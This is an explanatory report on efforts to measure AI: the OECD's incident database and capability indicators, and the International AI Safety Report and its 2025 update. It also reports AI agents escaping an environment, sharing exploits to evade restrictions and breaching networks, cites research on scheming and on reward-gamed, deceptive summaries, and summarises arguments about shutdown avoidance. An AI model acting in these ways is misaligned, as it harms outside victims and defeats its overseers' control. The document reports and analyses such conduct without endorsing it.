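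On these estimates, bad responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the relevant conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. The researchers' simulation gives only a 59% chance that use grew without an increase in harm per conversation.

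Matching entries in the OECD's data rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. These numbers are far too small to establish a trend.

Changes in the classifier are harder to check. In November 2024 the OECD replaced an older machine-learning system with the language models it uses now. Its description of the method was the same in December 2026 as in September 2025, but the explanations attached to recent entries mention categories, such as "Beneficial Use", that are not in the description. The instructions to the models may well have changed, but outsiders can't tell when, or how this affected the count. The description also gives two daily averages, around 10 entries and around 30, and only the second fits the recent figures.

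Hazards complicate the count further because many of them are opinions. Of the 20 newest entries in the OECD's list in early December, 12 were hazards. They included warnings about AI from the head of MI6, Bill Gates and Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Perset and Aranda allow AI-related risks to count as hazards, so the total rises whenever prominent people talk more about AI risk.

Users can filter out the hazards, but the OECD's software labels events inconsistently. It classed one case as an incident even though bank staff in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photos. Yet it classed AI-enabled cyberattacks on two Greek ministries, which officials stopped before they did any damage, as a hazard. Both cases were near misses and should have been classed as hazards.

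### Comparison with the AI Incident Database

Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which to include and how to group them. The database had 1,460 incidents when the OECD had 14,530 entries. Its definition of an incident covers alleged harms and near harms, so it counts some events as incidents that the OECD would class as hazards.

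Human editing produces fewer duplicates, but the numbers depend on how the editors and volunteers spend their time. The AI Incident Database received 84% of all its submissions from 123 named contributors. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), some of them from working through older reports. The additions included a cluster from Kosovo, which may reflect a search for Kosovan cases more than a surge in harm there. Neither database is therefore a good guide to trends, though the AI Incident Database is better for finding out what happened in a particular case.

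Both also miss a great deal. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widely spread harm. A credit-scoring system that penalises people in certain postcodes may never make the news, especially in a country with few technology reporters. The OECD's recent entries do include local stories from Bulgaria, Serbia and Vietnam, so its coverage is not limited to English-language news. The AI Incident Database (2026) makes a related point about fraud, noting that the same basic scam can operate in many countries but usually imitates someone or something familiar to local people.

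*When AI Fails, What's Next?* examines 9,705 entries from three databases and describes a similar bias towards what companies, courts, regulators and journalists make visible. Technical failures are also easy to miss. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue aims their users did not intend, argues that the press is unlikely to cover such behaviour when nobody dies. Because so much harm goes unreported, Mengesha and colleagues think even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm.

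### The agent incidents of 2026

The OECD's database includes the best-known agent incidents that companies disclosed in 2026. Among them are the Hugging Face breach and the takeover of DseWiki, a German programming site where OpenAI's agents posted more than 18,000 messages to share exploits and evade restrictions. The software combined these two incidents in a single entry, so the database merges different events as well as splitting single events into several entries. The AI Incident Database also has an entry on the wiki agents, which combines press reports with OpenAI's account of the damage its models had done to outsiders.

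The OECD's *OpenAI Bots Escape and Attempt Cyber Attack, Prompting Safety Warnings* (2026) appeared a day later and describes 700 agents that had escaped an internal environment and planned an attack. The attached explanation focuses on future risks from AI, as if the story were mainly a hazard.

An entry's date can also be later than the incident it describes. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June, but the OECD has an entry on the breach dated 10 November, when the prime minister announced a new AI regulator in response. Anyone using entry dates to study how often agents escape would date that breach five months late.

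Companies are partly responsible for these delays. According to Calcalist, OpenAI discussed the wiki incident publicly only after Reuters had reported it, and conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand". The OECD cannot count an escape that a company keeps secret and no journalist discovers. Its total also does not distinguish between an agent that hacks another company and a South Korean student who used AI to cheat in an exam. Reading the entries on agents is therefore a better way to learn how capable AI has become than counting them.

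### A standard form for reporting incidents

The OECD has tried to reduce its dependence on the press by designing a form that anyone could use to report an incident. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 criteria from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the four systems, and the other 19 fill gaps. Seven are mandatory:

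- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation responsible for it are optional fields on the form. This makes it easier for a victim or bystander to complete, but anyone checking whether two reports concern the same event would need those details.

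The Global Partnership on AI approved the framework in December 2024. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it, but there is no public sign that any government has adopted it as its own reporting form. The OECD uses many of the criteria to label its news entries. It also planned to test the form by letting people submit reports directly to the database, but in December 2026 it was still developing the submission system.

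As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting duties only in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. The EU's rules do not require authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive. The California and New York laws apply to a few frontier developers, cover only the most serious incidents and do not require public disclosure. Australia's planned regulator would also require companies to report incidents quickly. Unless such rules also require publication, the OECD will still have to rely on journalists to learn what companies have told their regulators.

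## The OECD AI Capability Indicators

Incident counts are a poor measure of AI capability, which the OECD assesses in a separate project. Its AI Capability Indicators, released on 3 June 2025, compare AI with nine human abilities, from language to handling objects. Each ability has a five-level scale. Level 1 covers things that computers have done for years, and a system at level 5 could do everything that people can do with that ability. The OECD put AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

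A team of OECD education researchers called AI and the Future of Skills runs the project. According to the OECD, the work took five years and involved more than 50 outside experts; 32 wrote the chapters of a technical report and 25 reviewed them. The OECD called the result a beta, or trial version, and asked for comments. The ratings describe AI as it was in November 2024.

### Why the OECD started from human abilities

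The OECD has tested 15-year-olds through its PISA survey for 25 years, and it runs a similar survey of adults' literacy, numeracy and problem solving. In a 2016 pilot, it asked experts how well AI would do on the adult survey. They judged that AI would perform like adults at level 2 on the survey's scale. On average, more than half of adults in OECD countries score at or below that level.

The team now hopes to build what it calls "a PISA for AI". *From PISA to AI*, an OECD blog post about the release, asks what anyone should conclude from OpenAI's o1 model scoring 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A minister can't tell from that score whether AI could negotiate a contract or control a rowdy classroom. A comparison with human abilities should be easier to use.

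Scales based on human abilities should also last longer than benchmarks, which developers have to replace as models master them. Human abilities change very slowly, so the OECD expects its scales to stay informative until AI surpasses the full range of those abilities. The team considered working from job tasks, as labour economists do, but a modern economy has tens of thousands of tasks, and most of them require several abilities at once.

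"Human level" depends on which humans and which tasks are meant. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the field average about 70% and the best models 85–88%. Those models beat the experts at answering exam questions, which is only a small part of a scientist's job.

The OECD's scales compare AI with different groups of people. On the vision scale, level 5 is ordinary human eyesight. On the creativity scale, level 4 means matching the general population, and level 5 requires work as good as that of world-class creators, such as an internationally bestselling autobiography. The OECD lists these inconsistent comparisons among the problems it still has to fix.

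### How experts built the scales

The OECD asked specialists to write each scale. Elena Messina alone wrote the one for manipulation (handling objects), while 14 people worked on social interaction. The specialists first decided what makes each ability hard for a machine. For manipulation, Messina considered the movements a task requires, the object, the surroundings and limits such as the time allowed. The specialists then described five levels, which the OECD wanted to differ in kind and not just in score. A robot at level 1 of the manipulation scale moves cereal boxes between fixed positions in a warehouse, one at level 3 can set a table, and one at level 5 can help someone get dressed.

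The next step was to match evidence about existing systems to the levels. The vision group had plenty of evidence. The OECD explains that the group's three authors placed 120 applications on the scale, drawn from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2 and many at levels 1 and 3. Only three reached level 4, and none reached level 5. The group also assessed 32 component skills, such as detecting motion, using published research, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT-4o's answers. It concluded that level 3 was the highest at which vision systems performed robustly.

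Other groups had much less evidence. Messina found 11 benchmark tasks for manipulation, but no benchmark that fully covered level 4 or 5. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark. Christian Lebiere rated knowledge, learning and memory mainly by analysing how systems are designed to work out what they could store, retrieve and learn.

Where tests were missing, the experts used their judgement. Baret, Révai and colleagues had examined how the project should use expert judgement, including how many experts a reliable assessment needs and how to combine their answers. But each rating in the June 2025 report is a single number with no margin of error, so readers can't tell which ratings the experts found difficult.

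The OECD also gives two versions of the rule for awarding a level. In its overview, the OECD requires a system to show "most aspects" of the level consistently and reliably, but in its chapter on method, a rating means that AI can manage "all aspects" of the ability up to that level. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had most of what level 3 of the language scale describes, but they invented facts, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went along. The OECD gave them a 3 for language, though they would have got a 2 under the stricter rule.

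### The nine ratings

The table gives the OECD's rating for each ability, the systems that earned it and some of what the next level would require.

| Ability | Rating | Systems that earned it | Needed for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o | Grasp context in every medium and keep learning |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot | Read body language and infer intentions |
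| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs and other symbolic AI | Reliably solve problems put in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing system | Refine work to suit its context |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | LLMs | Evaluate its own knowledge and use unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs | Learn step by step from the world |
| Vision | 3 | The best vision systems, such as those in advanced self-driving cars | Cope with large changes in lighting and objects |
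| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Handle varied objects amid moderate clutter |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Do multi-step tasks and work reliably with people |

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, for example by recognizing when one doesn't know the answer. Robotic intelligence means combining the other abilities to act independently in the physical world.

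The ratings are close together because the scales were designed with what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so nearly any field would have been rated somewhere in the middle. A 2 for manipulation and a 2 for problem solving are therefore not evidence that AI was equally far behind people at both.

Even within one scale, the same rating can cover very different systems. GPT-4o and AIBO, a robot pet, both got a 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o got it because it has a strong memory for conversations, although it has no body or sense of identity. AIBO got it for having a body and a basic identity, although it is much worse at solving social problems. Someone worried about chatbots manipulating lonely people would want to know how persuasive a system is, which doesn't depend on whether it has a body.

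No single system earned all the ratings. LLMs set the level for language, but the OECD rated them only level 2 for creativity and, in its blog post, level 1 for problem solving. AlphaZero earned the level 3 rating for creativity with its surprising strategies. That rating is generous for a program that plays board games, since the level 3 description also includes integrating ideas across different fields.

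### The problem-solving scale in full

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale. In shortened form, it reads:

| Level | What an AI system can do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Identify and solve unstructured real-world problems that involve social complexity, require methods from several fields and affect other problems. It combines technical, social and unspoken practical knowledge, handles ethical difficulties, resolves conflicts and forms long-term relationships. |
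| 4 | Solve everyday common-sense problems and some professional ones, in fields such as medicine, law and journalism. It can recognise in a complex social setting which problems need solving, and it learns from experience. |
| 3 | Solve problems described in everyday language by turning them into structured models. Examples are the word problems in standardised tests of mathematics, science, medicine or engineering. It can also reason about people's intentions, and about social and ethical problems that someone describes directly. |
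| 2 | Solve problems described in the usual technical terms of a field. It combines calculation with reasoning about matters such as space and time, and predicts how a situation might change. |
| 1 | Solve structured problems that someone has specified precisely, for example as equations or logical constraints. Typical tasks are scheduling and making simple diagnoses from test results. |

Suppose a hospital needs a rota for its nurses. At level 1, someone gives the system every nurse, shift and rule as a set of constraints, and it finds a schedule that satisfies them. At level 2, it can also predict how a shortage on Monday night would affect the rest of the week. At level 3, the ward manager can describe the problem in an ordinary email. A level 4 system would detect, without being asked, that the rota was driving nurses to resign. At level 5, it could help settle the dispute between nurses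 and management that caused the bad rota.

Symbolic AI, which works with explicit facts and rules, earned the rating of 2. It includes STRIPS, a planning method from 1971, and model checkers, which check whether a design can reach a forbidden state. These systems far outperform people, but only in narrow fields where someone has already put the problem into a form the system can use.

LLMs did not fit the scale well. They could take a problem stated in everyday language, which is a level 3 skill, but the problems they could handle were closer to level 1, and they were too unreliable for level 3. The OECD's experts thought this was still true of the preview version of o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. On a scale like this, a system at level 3 should also manage levels 1 and 2. LLMs could do some of the harder things while failing at easier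 ones, so a single level would give a misleading picture of their abilities.

Placing word problems at level 3 was reasonable when the project was under way. Davis (2023) concluded in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* that no AI system could reliably solve word problems that combined elementary knowledge with common sense. By late 2024 that was much less clear, and the OECD accepted that many researchers might disagree with its ratings.

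### The reviewers' objections

The 25 reviewers came from AI, psychology and education. Some assessed the whole framework in late 2024, while others checked individual scales. The OECD acknowledges the limitations they identified. Good tests exist for language and vision, but not for social interaction or creativity. The scales overlap, leave out some abilities and don't account for groups of AI systems working together. Some scales compare AI with average people, while others compare it with experts.

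The scales are also inconsistent about hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to state false things confidently. Systems overcome it at level 5 of the knowledge, learning and memory scale. Critical thinking also appears only at level 5 of the language scale, but a system can critically evaluate its own knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD says this reflects different views of how hard the problem is to fix and that it may need to make the scales consistent.

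The OECD mostly accepted the objections and promised to deal with them later. It used expert judgement where tests were missing and opened an online repository for researchers to submit better ones. It planned to survey experts every month from 2026, modelling the survey on the University of Chicago's panel of economists. It also planned to hold a workshop that year on where new tests were most needed, and to start developing them in 2027.

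The June report referred readers to a technical volume for the details, but the OECD did not publish it until 14 November 2025. The OECD says the volume responds to the initial feedback and adds a draft scale for consciousness. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) therefore lists ten indicators instead of the beta's nine. Leaving consciousness out of the beta was sensible because researchers have no agreed test for it, and a rating would add little to a tool for comparing AI with the demands of jobs.

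The most important planned fix was a new set of ratings covering newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The team's blog post promised it for early 2026. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, from around that time, still described the indicators as a beta and named keeping them current as one of two priorities for the year. In June the project's web page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no revised ratings, and there was still no public sign of any in December 2026. By then the official ratings were two years old, a lag that matters more the faster AI improves.

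### From ratings to jobs

The team's other priority for 2026 was to link the ratings to jobs. It would determine what level of each ability an occupation requires, then measure how far AI falls short. The OECD proposed to start with O*NET, an American database of about 900 occupations. People who know the jobs would judge a sample of them, and AI tools and statistical methods would extend their judgements to the rest.

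The OECD illustrates this with one teaching task, adapting lessons to different students' needs and interests. This table compares the levels the OECD suggests for the task with the November 2024 ratings.

| Ability | Level the task requires | AI's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The average gap is about 2.3 levels by the simplest calculation, though the OECD's method may differ. If a new assessment raised AI to level 4 for problem solving, the gap there would close and the average would fall to 1.7. An improvement too small to earn a new level would not change the average.

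The teacher's levels are tentative, and level 5 for language looks too high. A system at that level can learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data, which few teachers can do and hardly any need to. Each level description combines many skills. When a job requires only one of the skills in level 5, the calculation treats AI as falling short on all of them, which can make the job look safer than it is.

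*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026), published in May, applied the approach across occupations with an "AI Capability Gap" index covering all nine abilities. A small gap means that AI is close to what the job requires. The smallest gaps were in administrative work, routine information processing and other tasks that can be reduced to rules. The largest were in occupations that depend on judgement, understanding people and taking responsibility for complex decisions. Some jobs were more exposed to language and reasoning systems, others to robots and machine vision.

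The index is meant to help with planning over the next five to ten years. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* says it is not a forecast of job losses. The index is presented as a comparison of jobs with current AI, but the only ratings the OECD had published were from November 2024. If the index uses those, they were already 18 months old when it appeared, and the true gaps for office work were probably smaller than it shows.

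Employment figures can't show whether the gaps are right. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* draws on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries and finds no widespread job losses from AI. Few firms said AI had played a major role in staff cuts, though the risk appeared larger for early-career and low-skilled workers. Firms take time to adopt new tools, and some never do, so AI may be able to do far more work than it does now.

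### The scale beside the proofs of 2026

AI's later achievements are the best test of the problem-solving scale. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A mathematician working on the same problem disputes the credit for the method. In December, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, in a five-page paper.

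Mathematicians had already stated both problems precisely, in the usual terms of their field, so they count as level 2 problems on the OECD's scale. Under a literal reading of the descriptions, a system that proves a famous theorem rates no higher than the planning software of 1971.

This happens because the levels depend on how messy a problem is and how much a system has to understand about people to make sense of it, but hardly on how difficult the solution is to find. Forbus and Kyllonen considered the range of possible solutions a system has to search, but they thought this had mattered mostly in the early stages of AI, and that the main remaining challenges lay in common sense and social reasoning. A theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades may need no social reasoning. It is hard because nearly all of the many possible lines of argument fail.

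Their choice makes more sense for the OECD's original purpose. Few jobs involve proving theorems, but many involve noticing that a colleague is upset or that a customer has asked for the wrong thing. A system that can solve Navier–Stokes might still run a hospital ward badly. But anyone using the scale to follow AI progress would miss one of the largest advances of 2026, which affects research more than most other jobs.

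A new assessment would probably still raise the rating, because today's models can handle the word problems that define level 3. METR found that they can also finish some software tasks that take a person about a week. It is harder to judge whether they reach level 4, which requires learning from experience and recognising problems in a complex social setting, because there are few good tests of either ability. The official rating might therefore well go from 2 to 3, which would show readers that AI can now do word problems but would not inform them about the theorems.

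A single level can cover a wide range of abilities. One of the OECD's own illustrations describes a pandemic in which AI is at level 3, the midpoint of the problem-solving scale. The AI spots the outbreak, runs experiments across dozens of robotic laboratories, proposes a treatment and helps to design a vaccine. An AI that passes school tests could apparently be at the same level, though the difference between the two matters to anyone estimating how soon AI will transform medical research.

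The metacognition scale has a similar problem at the top. In its example for level 5, an assistant has to find a file whose name refers to "an eclipse or similar" and email it to someone called Jason. The assistant must decide how close a match is good enough and check that it has access to the email system. By 2026 this was a routine job for an AI agent. Yet the general description of level 5 is much more demanding, and includes managing long-term tasks and deciding when to delegate or give up. Two assessors could reasonably give the same agent quite different ratings, depending on whether they relied on the description or the example.

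All the scales end at human performance. The OECD may extend them to cover "qualitatively superhuman" AI, meaning systems that do things people cannot do at all, as opposed to systems that do human tasks faster or more accurately. A machine that proved more theorems in a week than all mathematicians do in a year might not count, because people can prove theorems too.

This matters because the OECD suggests using level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the full range of human abilities). It says that while level 5 remains out of reach, policymakers can weigh "AGI-level" risks against evidence instead of conjecture. That could be falsely reassuring. An AI system doesn't need to be able to dress a patient, or even have a body, to break into a computer network or speed up AI research. A government that waited for level 5 in manipulation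 before taking such risks seriously could act too late.

The scale would need to measure the difficulty of finding a solution separately, because a precisely stated theorem would stay near the bottom however many levels of the same kind were added. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this approach. It uses 18 scales with no upper limit to describe what each test question demands, and an LLM applies the scoring rules to thousands of questions. A hard proof could then score very high for reasoning and zero for social understanding. Kyllonen co-wrote the paper, as did José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin Jiang-Chen, who wrote the OECD's metacognition scale.

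*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* bases the levels on the share of people who could solve a problem. If each level meant a tenfold smaller share, a problem that one person in ten can solve would be at level 1, and one that only one in a million can solve would be at level 6. The scale would then show progress at the expert level as clearly as progress at the beginner level. The method is hard to apply at the top, because no one can measure the share of people able to solve a problem that nobody has solved. Such scales are also harder to explain. The OECD chose five levels so that people outside the field could follow them, and a minister would probably prefer "level 3 out of 5" to 18 separate scores with no maximum.

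## The first International AI Safety Report and its updates, 2024 to 2025

The OECD asked experts to design scales and rate AI on them. The *International AI Safety Report* instead summarises published research for governments and assesses how far to trust it. It includes no original testing, so almost every figure in it comes from a company, a university or a testing organisation. Much therefore depends on who reviews the research and how they handle conflicting findings.

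### Who writes the Report

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025 and lists 96 contributors: Bengio as chair, 30 writers, 32 senior advisers and the 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The contributors held a range of views. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, one of the writers, is known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, while Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, has warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

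Thirty governments, the OECD, the EU and the UN each nominated one member of the Panel. Some members are researchers, such as China's Yi Zeng, and others are officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department. Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. The later updates describe the Panel's role as "technical feedback only". Governments therefore can't strike out sentences they dislike, whereas they can when they approve the summaries of the UN's climate assessments.

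A secretariat organises the work. For the first edition, eight of its ten staff worked for the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. The other two worked for Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio is based. The British government also holds the copyright. Bengio writes that the government agreed to give the scientists complete independence, but outsiders cannot fully verify this.

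Nineteen civil society groups and 14 companies reviewed the text. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu. OpenAI, whose models produced many of the most striking results in the Report, is not listed as a reviewer.

The first International AI Safety Report covers research published before its evidence cut-off of 5 December 2024. It includes work that had not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review, but sources were checked for signs of quality such as a clear method and a fair discussion of objections. An asterisk in the reference list marks sources published by an AI company and preprints with at least half their authors working for one.

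The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It can say that a safeguard often fails, but not that governments should require a better one. Most chapters end with the gaps in the evidence and the difficulties policymakers face, and these passages are often the most useful for judging how reliable the report's figures are.

The group had tried the process on a shorter version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which it presented at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The interim report's main finding on safeguards was that many technical methods reduce risk but none can prove that a system is safe. The full edition added a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and gave more space to gaps in the evidence.

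### How the writers record disagreement

Experts differ most clearly in the chapter on loss of control. The report uses this term for hypothetical situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It describes experts' views on how likely this is: "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur". A third group thinks the likelihood is modest but the harm could be so severe that the risk still deserves attention.

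This is a fair description of a divided field, but "some" is vague. The International AI Safety Report doesn't specify how many experts belong to each group or what probability any of them would give, so a reader can't tell whether the experts are evenly split or one of these views is rare.

The International AI Safety Report explains why experts disagree about the risk of an AI system taking control from people. A system would need the ability to take control and would also have to use it. The report found broad agreement that the systems of 2024 lacked this ability. Whether a future system would use it depends largely on how training goes wrong.

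One way is for people to reward the wrong thing. In one experiment the report describes, people had limited time to judge an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations. Another way is for a system to learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards. Researchers trained a system to pick up a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location.

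Neither system was dangerous. People who worry about more capable systems argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve without interference, so a system with a mistaken goal would have a reason to avoid being shut down. Some mathematical models support this, but the best-known ones falsely assume that all the ways a system could generalise from its training are equally likely. They also rely on the idea of an AI system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly. Training with human feedback has also reduced some kinds of bad behaviour, so it isn't obvious that the problem gets worse as systems improve.

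Experts were just as divided about the pace of progress. Some expected more computing power and data, with refinements to existing methods, to be enough to reach roughly human-level AI. They pointed out that scale had already overcome many earlier limitations. Others thought current systems relied too much on memorised patterns. In one study, adding obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school maths problems reduced the accuracy of o1-preview, then one of OpenAI's best models, by 17.5%.

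The International AI Safety Report concludes that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. If progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out AI systems capable of escaping human control within several years; otherwise, such systems are unlikely in that time. The report is a weak forecast because it treats every pace as possible, but governments can still use it to decide what to monitor, since the pace of progress is easier to measure than the probability of losing control.

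### Capability in the January 2025 Report

The writers mostly measured capability with benchmarks. The table gives some of the largest changes they reported.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 33% (GPT-4, June 2023) | 70% (o1-preview, September 2024) |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | About 5% (2021) | 94.8% (o1, 2024) |
| Real software problems (part of SWE-bench) | 22% (April 2024) | 45% (August 2024) |
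| Finding security flaws in software from a US government contest | 21% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 79% (o1, September 2024) |
| Questions about releasing a biological weapon | 15% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 80% (o1, September 2024) |

Much of the improvement came from o1, which reasons step by step. The International AI Safety Report cited a study in which AI agents did better than human experts on research engineering tasks when both had two hours, but worse when both had eight.

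The International AI Safety Report also listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do: perform useful household work as a robot, consistently avoid false statements, or complete long projects, such as several days of programming, without help. The claim about long projects went out of date quickly, as METR's results from November 2026 show.

The Report's statements about hacking became outdated just as quickly. In January 2025 it stated that no published system had broken into a real network on its own, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's network on their own. The breach did not meet the Report's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop the agents, but it involved abilities that the Report had described as rudimentary.

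### Training inputs and their growth

The most precise figures in the Report concern what developers put into their models. The writers estimated how fast each input was growing at the frontier:

- **Training compute:** 4 times a year
- **Training data:** 2.5 times a year
- **Electricity for training:** 3 times a year
- **Efficiency of training algorithms:** 3 times a year, with more uncertainty
- **Efficiency of hardware:** 1.3 times a year

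Algorithmic efficiency means getting the same performance from less compute. It multiplies the effect of a larger training run:

growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency = 4 × 3 = 12 times a year

Over three years, this comes to 12³, or about 1,700 times. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the three-year figure would be 8³, or about 500 times. The rate of algorithmic improvement, the least certain number in the list, therefore changes the result by a factor of more than three, even with the same compute estimate.

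If the trend continued, the largest models at the end of 2026 would use about 100 times as much training compute as the largest of 2023, and those of 2030 about 10,000 times as much. The International AI Safety Report cited an analysis of whether electricity, chips, data or delays in moving information between chips would prevent this growth. It seemed feasible until 2030, though the largest training runs would by then need one to five gigawatts of power, and developers might run out of human-written text from the internet. The report expressed much less confidence about how capable the resulting models would be.

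### Harms with numbers and harms without

Figures on harm were scarcer. For each risk, the next table pairs one figure from the January Report with the question governments would most like to answer.

| Risk | A figure in the Report | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content | 43% of people in the UK aged 16 or over said they had seen a deepfake in the past six months | How often criminals use fakes for fraud or blackmail |
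| Manipulation of public opinion | In an experiment, people shared about 12% of fake news, whether AI or a person had written it | How far such content changes beliefs or votes |
| Biological weapons | Evaluators preferred o1's plans to those of experts with PhDs 72% of the time | Whether a novice could carry out such a plan |
| Job losses | AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies | The long-term effect on employment and wages |
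| Loss of control | No probability | How likely it is, and when it might happen |

Most of these figures measure exposure to AI or its performance in tests, neither of which necessarily leads to harm. For example, someone with an excellent plan for a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to carry it out.

The gaps have different causes. Victims of sexual deepfakes may be too embarrassed to report them, and banks don't like to admit that fraudsters have fooled them. Governments keep much of the evidence on biological weapons secret, and international treaties restrict testing. For false information, the problem is partly what researchers choose to study. A review of 99 studies of fake news found that only eight had tried to measure its direct effects.

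A few results came closer to measuring harm. One study found that ChatGPT had reduced the number of writing jobs on an online marketplace by 2% four months after its release, and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%. This is good evidence about freelance writers on one website, but a finance minister can't use it to predict employment as a whole.

In its chapter on reliability, the International AI Safety Report mentions the OECD's incident database as a way to learn from past failures, but doesn't use its count. It says there is limited evidence on how widespread such failures are. Leaving out the count was sensible because duplicates and changing press coverage affect the OECD's total.

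### Results that arrived after the cut-off

Between the cut-off on 5 December and publication in January, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The report was already written, so Bengio added a signed note at the front.

In the note, Bengio says that o3 achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had thought was out of reach until recently. The results suggested that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that giving a model more computing power to work on each problem could overcome some of its limitations. He also mentions R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that this approach was getting cheaper.

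Bengio did not revise the risk assessments. In the note, he asks readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the assessments were written, and says there was not yet any evidence of o3's real-world effects. Footnotes in the summary and several chapters refer to the note. This was a good way to handle late news, but readers had to work out for themselves which conclusions still held.

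### The first Key Update, October 2025

Someone who consulted the January Report in September 2025 would have relied on evidence at least nine months old, so the team began to publish short Key Updates between full editions. In the foreword to the first update, Bengio writes that a yearly publication could not keep pace with a field that can change significantly within months, and sometimes weeks.

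The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on capabilities and what they mean for risk. The best models were now solving five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, had risen from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%. The 50% task horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that models complete half the time, had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, doubling roughly every four months.

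The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had reached about 26% by August. The update compares this with models released in early 2024, which scored under 5%. But *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), an article published the same day as the update, put the score at about 5% at the beginning of 2025. The improvement therefore took either about eight months or more than a year, depending on the source. One analysis cited in the update also estimates that about 30% of the test's own chemistry and biology answers are wrong.

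The biggest change since January was in how developers improved their models. Earlier gains had come mostly from larger training runs, but many of the largest gains now came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, and from letting models work on each problem for longer. Training runs were still growing, and the four largest models so far had all come out in 2025. But training compute, the input the January Report had tracked most carefully, had become a poorer guide to how quickly AI was improving.

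Bengio and colleagues contrasted these gains with much weaker results on realistic work. The best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software company and fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation. On open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. Some benchmark scores were also suspect. Up to 35% of the text in models' answers on SWE-bench Verified matched the benchmark, compared with 18% for similar tests, which suggests that the models had seen the problems during training.

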